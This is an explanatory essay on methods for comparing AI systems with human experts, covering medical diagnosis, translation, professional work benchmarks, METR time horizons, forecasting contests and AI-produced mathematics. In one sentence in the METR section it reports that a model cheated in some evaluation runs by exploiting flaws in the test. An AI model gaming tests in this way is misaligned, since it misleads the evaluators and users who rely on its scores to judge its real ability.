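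Microsoft's evidence on external validation is stronger than it first appears. The developers did not see the 56 newest teaching cases until they had settled their methods, which guards against tuning the system to the test. But these cases came from the same journal as the other 248, so they are not full external validation. The emergency cases come much closer because they are from a different source and describe more ordinary patients. The AI's accuracy fell by only three points on them. The Boston study has no comparable check. All 76 of its patients came from one teaching hospital, and results could differ at a small community hospital with less detailed records.

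### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One reason image-reading systems lose accuracy at a new hospital is that they can learn features unrelated to disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and about 1% of those in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health.

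The network could identify the source of an X-ray almost every time, partly from the small metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Knowing the source was very useful for the task. The team measured performance as the chance that a system ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above everyone else, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.86.

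The trained network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals. It scored 0.82 on images from a third, Indiana University, where it could not use an image's source to help predict pneumonia. If the team had compared it with radiologists only on the first set, its use of hospital markers would have counted as skill at finding pneumonia. Testing it on more images from the same two hospitals would have made that score more precise without revealing the mistake.

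Skin cancer software has had a similar problem. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial system on photographs of harmless moles with and without the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. The system correctly cleared 84% of the moles without ink but 46% with it, though a dermatologist would have ignored the ink. Doctors tend to mark moles that worry them, so ink had probably been a useful sign of cancer in the training photographs.

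Experiments like this one are easy to add to any study of past cases. Researchers can change something that shouldn't matter, such as ink on the skin or a marker in the corner of an X-ray, and see whether the AI's answer changes. If it does, a high score on the original images is weak evidence of medical skill.

Text can contain such clues too. A record written after a doctor has ordered a scan for a blood clot suggests that somebody already suspected one, and a model can use this without working out the diagnosis from the symptoms. A colleague reading the notes would reasonably do the same, but a model that relies on such clues would do worse as the first to see a patient. Researchers could estimate the effect by deleting the treating doctors' orders and opinions from the record and running the model again. Microsoft's benchmark avoids most of this problem because the AI sees a test result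 only after requesting it. However, every patient in the benchmark had a disease that the editors of a leading medical journal considered worth publishing, which is a clue that both doctors and models can use.

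## Blind grading and timing of professional work

Much professional work produces something longer than a diagnosis, such as a translated article, a budget or a change to a program, and there is no single correct version to check it against. To compare AI with people on such work, researchers give both the same assignment and judge the results. Some ask graders to compare the two versions without telling them which one the AI made. Others run an automated test, which is common for software. Researchers can also time professionals on each task and then find out which lengths of task an AI system can manage.

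All of these methods leave researchers with many choices, and early claims about machine translation show how much those choices can affect the result.

### Microsoft's claim of parity in translation

In March 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine and human translations.

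That definition makes parity easy to reach with a small study, but this study was large. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time. They rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100, without knowing whether a machine had written it. Each version of the test set received at least 1,827 ratings, and the team excluded workers who failed to notice deliberately damaged sentences.

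Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and the professional translators averaged 68.5. The professionals scored significantly higher than a version at 67.3, which people had made by correcting Google's output, so the study had enough ratings to detect a gap of little more than one point, and a shortage of ratings doesn't explain the tie. The choice of human translation made a bigger difference, since another human version of the same articles, published by the organisers of an annual translation contest, averaged only 62.1. Hassan and colleagues knew that this version contained errors and reasonably used the better one as their benchmark.

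Two other teams then tested the same translations under different conditions.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience which of two translations, one human and one machine, conveyed the Chinese better. When the translators saw isolated sentences, they chose the machine 103 times and the human 86 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. When they saw whole articles, they chose the human 104 times and the machine 74 times, a statistically significant difference.

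Some translation mistakes are visible only to raters who read the whole article. In a six-sentence story about a parking app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used three different names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of the sentences may find nothing wrong with the name.

The question raters were asked mattered too. Microsoft's crowdworkers had rated only accuracy. Läubli and colleagues asked a separate group of translators, who didn't see the Chinese, which text was better English. This group preferred the human version even for isolated sentences, by 106 to 66.

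Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the Chinese sentences in the test set had been translated from English, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. This was a problem because translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the translated sentences in this test set did have a less varied vocabulary. Toral and colleagues also compared professional translators with bilingual researchers who had no translation training.

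| What changed | Closer to Microsoft's test | Closer to professional practice |
|---|---|---|
| Text shown to raters | Single sentences: machine preferred, 103 to 86 (not significant) | Whole articles: human preferred, 104 to 74 (significant) |
| Original language of the source | English: machine ahead by 0.29 (not significant) | Chinese: human ahead by 0.74 (significant) |
| Raters | Non-experts: human ahead by 0.38 (not significant) | Professional translators: human ahead by 1.05 (significant) |

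The last two rows use a score that the team calculated from raters' rankings. In all three rows, the translations come from the same system and the same professionals.

The panels were small. Läubli and colleagues had four raters per question, while Toral and colleagues had two professionals and only eight articles originally in English. But Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the crowdworkers' ratings from Microsoft's study. When they kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translators had a significant lead. This is the most convincing result because it required no new raters and no change to what the raters saw.

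It is fair to conclude that the 2018 system was close to professional quality but had not reached it. Even with whole articles in front of them, professional translators preferred the machine's version in 37% of their judgements. More such claims followed in 2019, including some of "super-human" translation. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) rejected every claim it examined except parity in translating English into German.

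Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence separately. Current language models read a whole document at once, so they are much less likely to translate one app's name three different ways. The old results therefore aren't evidence of how good machine translation is now. But they show that raters can miss a real difference when they see too little of the work, which can happen as easily with a legal contract or a computer program as with a news story.

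### Two tests of paid work, two different pictures

Two papers from October 2025 tested AI on a wide range of professional work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, found that the best AI agent could do only 2.5% of projects acceptably.

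| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, who based them on their own work | Freelancers who had already done the projects for pay |
| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | Designs, videos, 3D models, architectural plans, data analysis |
| Average time a person needed | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
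| Who graded | Experts in the same occupation, without knowing which version came from AI | Evaluators who compared the AI's work with the freelancer's |
| What counted as success | At least as good as the professional's version | At least as good as the freelancer's version |
| Best AI at launch | Just under half | 2.5% |

The two definitions of success are nearly the same, so most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks. Language models produce text and tables directly. An agent making a video or a 3D model has to operate other software and check how the result looks, and models in 2025 were poor at both.

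Length also matters, because one bad part can spoil a whole project. If a model does each hour's work acceptably 90% of the time, and a single bad hour makes a project fail, the model would complete 48% of seven-hour projects and 5% of 29-hour projects. These figures are close to the actual scores partly by luck, since real mistakes aren't independent and half of the Remote Labor Index projects took under 12 hours. But a model that is equally reliable at each hour's work can clearly have very different success rates on short and long projects.

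GDPval's tasks also came with the background material a professional would need, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context. A freelance brief may leave more to the worker's judgement.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on OpenAI's test at launch, which makes it less plausible that OpenAI designed the test to flatter its own products. But a company that sells AI for office work still has reason to choose office tasks, just as researchers who study the risk of automation have reason to choose projects that stretch current systems. Neither set of tasks is a random sample of paid work. Someone could cite the first paper to claim that AI "matches professionals at their jobs" and the second to claim that it "can't do real work."

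The second claim is out of date. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Two models from earlier in the year scored about 21%. The best score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months.

A person wouldn't score 100% on this test, so 41.3% doesn't mean less than half of human ability. If a second, equally good freelancer did every project, graders would sometimes prefer the first freelancer's version. If they rated the two versions as equally good in 20% of cases and split the rest evenly, the second freelancer would score 60%. The same reasoning applies to GDPval, where a score of 50% is somewhat below parity if graders ever declare a tie. Both tests would be easier to interpret if researchers had paid a second professional to do at least some of the tasks.

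An employer may also apply a different standard from a grader who compares two files. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, which published the article. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two were the highest-ranked models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The tasks come from one small organisation, but the result usefully complements the Remote Labor Index result from the same month.

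### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage score is hard to compare across tests, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which they call the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The calculation has five steps:

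1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions and a program that scores the result. The version in use for most of 2026 had 228 tasks.
2. Professionals attempt the tasks while METR times them.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times.
4. Researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the model's probability of success for each task length.
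5. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time, the curve is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*).

Here *α* reflects the model's overall ability, and *β* is how much harder tasks become for that model each time their length doubles. The horizon is the value of *t* that makes the right-hand side zero, where the model has a 50% chance of success.

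For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's spring 2026 estimate that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. The two horizons are three doublings apart, which makes *β* about 0.46. On that curve, a model succeeds at 61% of six-hour tasks, 39% of 24-hour tasks and 20% of 96-hour tasks.

A model's time horizon therefore depends heavily on the reliability a user needs. If the same curve held up to 99% reliability, the 99% horizon would be under a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The figure of under a minute is only an illustration, but it shows why a model with a 12-hour horizon may still need supervision on small jobs.

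A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which kinds of task it handles reliably can choose those and get a success rate well above 50%.

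### The people behind the clock

Most of the medical studies compared the AI with a few experts. METR instead uses the time people take to complete tasks as the scale for measuring models, so an error in those times changes every model's time horizon.

METR times skilled professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended a leading university. It gives them the same instructions as the AI and asks them to work as quickly as possible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, for example, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the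 tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates how long a task takes people. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records a two-hour task, though a typical professional would evidently need longer. Tasks therefore look shorter than they are, which understates what the models can do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

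A larger error may run in the opposite direction. The participants had never seen the code before, whereas most programmers work on projects they know. On a handful of problems in METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of a maintainer's time. The sample was too small to give a reliable conversion rate, but the effect is far larger than that of leaving out failures.

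The right human time to compare a model against depends on whom the model would replace. A company choosing between a model and a new freelancer should use the time an outsider takes. If the company would otherwise give the job to the programmer who wrote the code, using the outsider's time makes the model look much more useful than it is.

METR accepts this criticism. Its estimates page says its task times probably overestimate how long experts need in their normal jobs, and it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or contractor could finish in two hours. METR defends its use of self-contained tasks as fair to both the AI and the people. It also says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in any job, because horizons differ greatly between fields and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

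### How far the estimates can be trusted

The estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

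The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which gives Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the best models could already do almost all of the tasks, and because METR had often guessed the human times for the longest ones instead of measuring them. By Metavert's count, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR marked all estimates above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

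As models approached the limit of the test, small analytical decisions also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

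METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length, however, would affect the growth rate. For instance, if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, its time estimates for long tasks would be too low, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

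Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found surprisingly little difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons between the earliest models in the table, but the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line for longer tasks, where the recent gains have been.

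METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. METR (2026) used the 228-task set to estimate a doubling time of a little over four months (131 days) for models released since 2023.

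The November update also included work that requires more judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems and grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers didn't consider any of the models' test designs useful, and that models graded the arguments less well than people did. Both tasks are hard to score automatically, so they are also hard to use for reinforcement learning, the training method behind many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The results suggest that a horizon measured on software can't be assumed to hold for work without a clear right answer.

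### Code that passes the tests

A program checks whether the work is good enough in most of METR's original tasks and in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. Epoch AI describes the procedure for SWE-bench Verified. A model receives the code of a real open-source project as it stood before a repair, along with a description of the problem, and writes a change to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the original repair and should now pass, as well as tests that passed before and should still pass. The second set checks that the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

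On a real project, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the shared code. In METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, The Decoder reports. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. According to LeadDev, the share ranged from half to two thirds, depending on the model.

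Maintainers don't always agree, and the same maintainer may be stricter on one day than another. To allow for this, METR included changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. If the maintainers approve 70% of those and 35% of the AI changes that passed the tests, the adjusted approval rate for the AI is 35 divided by 70, or 50%. Without the adjustment, a reader might blame the AI for rejections that reflect only the maintainers' inconsistency. METR's finding that about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would be rejected includes this adjustment.

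Some complaints were about quality, such as code that would be hard for others to maintain. But daily.dev also lists changes that broke other parts of the program or did not properly fix the problem, so the tests missed real faults as well as poor style. On average, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI because the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and the accepted human changes had already been through that process. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models may write code that maintainers like better. daily.dev notes some evidence that maintainers' approval had been rising more slowly than test scores,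 but METR considers this result weaker than the main one.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular repair, so an equally good repair can fail because, for example, it gives a function a different name. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks were faulty in some way. That share is small compared with the half that maintainers rejected, so this benchmark's tests appear to have been too lenient more often than too strict.

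A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified is therefore good evidence that a model can make the tests pass on 80% of these problems, but not that a project would accept 80% of its code. METR has run a randomised trial on a separate question, whether working with AI makes programmers faster.

### What a finished piece of work doesn't show

Work samples can reveal weaknesses that an exam would miss. A multiple-choice test of Chinese would not have shown that Microsoft's system changed an app's name from one sentence to the next. A model can correctly describe every function in a programming language and still write a fix that breaks another part of the program. Completing a long task requires a model to combine many skills and detect its own mistakes, so success on whole projects is much better evidence of how it would perform at work than a high exam score.

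But researchers usually clarify the assignment first. METR writes clear and complete tasks so that both the AI and a contractor know what to do. A real client who asks for "a simpler report" may want fewer pages, fewer figures or a different conclusion, and the worker has to find out which. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR says that performance also falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

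Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference from real work is huge. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies, Naam calculates that METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. However, Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from the models' scores on a general index of ability, rather than taking them from METR's measurements.

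The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible as written. To reach 80% overall, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others. On the curve from the earlier example, this would make the 80% horizon eight times shorter, even though the model was no less capable. Impossible requests could explain part of Naam's gap, and unclear instructions and unfamiliar code could explain more of it. To find out how much is due to the AI, the companies would need to measure how often their own employees complete the same requests.

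Most work-sample tests leave out the client. A freelancer can ask what the client meant, send a draft and revise it after a complaint. In GDPval and SWE-bench Verified, the AI submits one version and the test ends. Such tests can miss that a model responds well to criticism, or that it fails to ask questions that would prevent mistakes.

The graders also don't bear the consequences of errors in the work. In a blind comparison, an ugly chart and a ruinous error in the accounts can each count as one loss. Suppose an AI system produces the better report 95 times out of 100 but makes a $1 million error in each of the other five, while a professional's reports are slightly worse but never contain such an error. The AI would easily win the comparison, but a firm that relied on it would lose $5 million for every 100 reports. Researchers could guard against this by asking graders to record the most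 serious error in each piece of work and estimate its cost, as well as choose the version they prefer.

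## Live contests, sealed forecasts and open problems

Researchers can avoid the main defect of retrospective tests by asking about future events or unsolved problems, or by using contest questions that only the organisers have seen. A model can't have memorised the answers or find them on the web, because they don't exist yet or haven't been published. Nobody can choose the questions by their outcomes either, as researchers do when they build an enriched test set in medicine.

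### How tests on past events leak the answer

Forecasting is a good example because researchers have tested it on both past and future events. A forecaster gives each event a probability, and a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

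Waiting for events can take months, so researchers often use backtesting. They ask about events that have already happened and try to restrict the model to information from before a chosen date. Several papers had suggested that language models could rival human forecasters. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, urged caution about such claims, because a backtest can give away the answer in several ways:

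- **Through the question.** Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher reuses the question in 2025. The answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had similar problems.
- **Through search.** Search engines often get dates wrong. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October.
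- **Through training.** Developers publish a date after which a model should know nothing, but it is only approximate. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) adds that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work, because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent.
- **Through other people's forecasts.** Many questions come from public prediction sites. A model that finds the crowd's forecast there can match human performance by copying it.

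When researchers write forecasting questions after the event from old news reports, the questions can hint at their answers. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question suggests that it happened. Even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions correctly.

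A modest leak can change the result of a comparison. Suppose a model would score 0.100 without leaked answers and humans score 0.080, where lower is better. If the model already knows the answers to a fifth of the questions, and those are as hard as the rest, its score falls to 0.080 and it appears to match the humans. Paleka and colleagues had no proof that leaks had inflated any particular claim, but they argued that nobody could rule it out.

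### ForecastBench and its human baseline

*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids most of these leaks by using only questions still open when a system submits its forecasts. Epoch AI says the benchmark combines market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, with dataset questions, which are generated automatically from sources such as share prices. The human baselines come from members of the public and from superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records.

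When the benchmark started, the typical member of the public ranked above every model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, later reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that models had overtaken the public. The best model, GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better).

In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The p-value for the difference from superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.15 is weak evidence of equality, so the claim of parity is more convincing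 for Cassi's system than for the other two.

The larger weakness is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. New questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they don't update the human baseline. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

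Market questions raise a further doubt because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether forecasters improved on that price. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. (Without a correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no real advantage would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.) Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the price. A program that copied the price would therefore have done about as well as either, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast.

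On dataset questions, which have no market price to copy, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in the institute's preliminary results in July. This is better evidence of an AI advantage, but it relies on the same 2024 human baseline, and language models are well suited to looking up large amounts of data.

### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, the forecasting platform, avoids the problem of an old baseline by having professionals and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

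| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which implies a 95% interval from roughly 6.5 points behind to 6 points ahead. The bots could still be somewhat better or worse than the professionals, but a deficit like the one in 2025 is very unlikely. This result and ForecastBench are good evidence that the best AI forecasting systems are now close to the best people on this kind of question.

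Those are only the best bots, however, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Professionals also took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Bots also enter contests open to the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

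A high rank is weaker evidence than a good average score, because contests can reward gambling. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who honestly answers 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. One who answers as if a particular party were certain to win scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for a much worse average of 0.5. But if several entrants gamble on each party, some will finish ahead of every honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a human contest who had tried to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. They found it unclear whether AI systems do this.

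The questions also cover only part of what people want from a forecaster. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes the inclusion of chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds. One such kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These forecasts are hard to score because only one side of the condition ever happens. Live tests are also of little use for long-range forecasts, because a model may be obsolete before anyone knows whether its forecasts were right.

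### A gold medal in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high school students six new problems over two days, each worth seven points. Scientific American explains that contestants have to write proofs that can run to several pages, so guessing the final answer isn't enough.

In 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it had the same two 4.5-hour sessions as the students, with no internet access or other tools. OpenAI ran the test itself, and three former medallists graded the proofs independently.

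These conditions are much fairer than those in most exam comparisons, but giving the model and the students equal time doesn't give them equal resources. The programmer Willison quotes a statement that the model "thinks for hours", whereas earlier ones took seconds or minutes. A company can also run many copies of a model in parallel during a four-and-a-half-hour session, while each student works alone. The Decoder reports that critics wanted to know more about the model's costs and training data. Without the costs, outsiders can't tell how much computing each solved problem took.

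The medal shows that the model could build a long argument on an unfamiliar problem and write it out well enough to satisfy expert graders. But the comparison is with talented teenagers, and the organisers choose problems they know a student can solve in a few hours. A research mathematician may spend years on a question without knowing whether it has an answer. Engineering is even less like the contest, because an engineer also has to keep a system working for years.

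In this case, research results did follow quickly. For the First Proof challenge in February 2026, eleven mathematicians supplied ten unpublished problems from their own work. They had solutions, but eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* says none of the problems had appeared online. OpenAI published attempts at all ten, and its model probably solved at least five. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* adds that experts found a mistake in another attempt that the company had been confident about, and that researchers had sometimes prompted the model to refine its reasoning. A year after the olympiad, OpenAI's models were solving previously unsolved problems.

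### Open problems need no human baseline

A correct proof of an open problem is a new result regardless of how well other people would have done. Researchers therefore don't have to recruit experts, pay them properly or choose between the average and the best expert as the comparison. Mathematicians' past failure to find a proof is already a kind of human baseline, but it is more demanding for some problems than for others. Hundreds of people may have worked on a famous conjecture for decades, while only the person who posed an obscure one may have tried to prove it.

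On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. They included the first proof that a strip of a certain width contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the new result ruled out a quarter of the region where those zeros could still have been.

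Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42% a few days after the release, and the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) put it at about 45% of the papers in November. Lean removes most of the need for graders. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but for the zeta result that statement is nine lines long, compared with 199 pages for the written paper.

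Human readers still have to check proofs that have no Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is very few, but errors can take longer than a day to find.

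Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the 17 million lines of Lean code as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

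The proof settles the hypothesis, whoever did most of the work. It also shows that an expert mathematician working with Claude could find a proof that no one had found since 1859. To know how often Claude would succeed on problems of similar difficulty, or how far it would have got with a less skilled partner, we would need a record of other attempts, including the failures.

### Why every attempt matters

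In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and estimated that the computing needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this as the cost per solution and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If nine attempts failed for each one that worked, each solution would have cost $20,000.

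A group of mathematicians that advises AI companies on such releases addressed this gap in September. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to publish the prompts, time and estimated cost behind each result. It also asks companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

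OpenAI followed part of this advice in October. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The zeta result was one of two exceptions to the standard procedure, and a person had edited its text for readability. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts gave the model.

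Knowing the number of attempts lets readers calculate a success rate. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those attempted. They note that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model got worse. And 9% isn't low for problems that specialists had left unsolved, since a mathematician with three hours for each would presumably solve very few.

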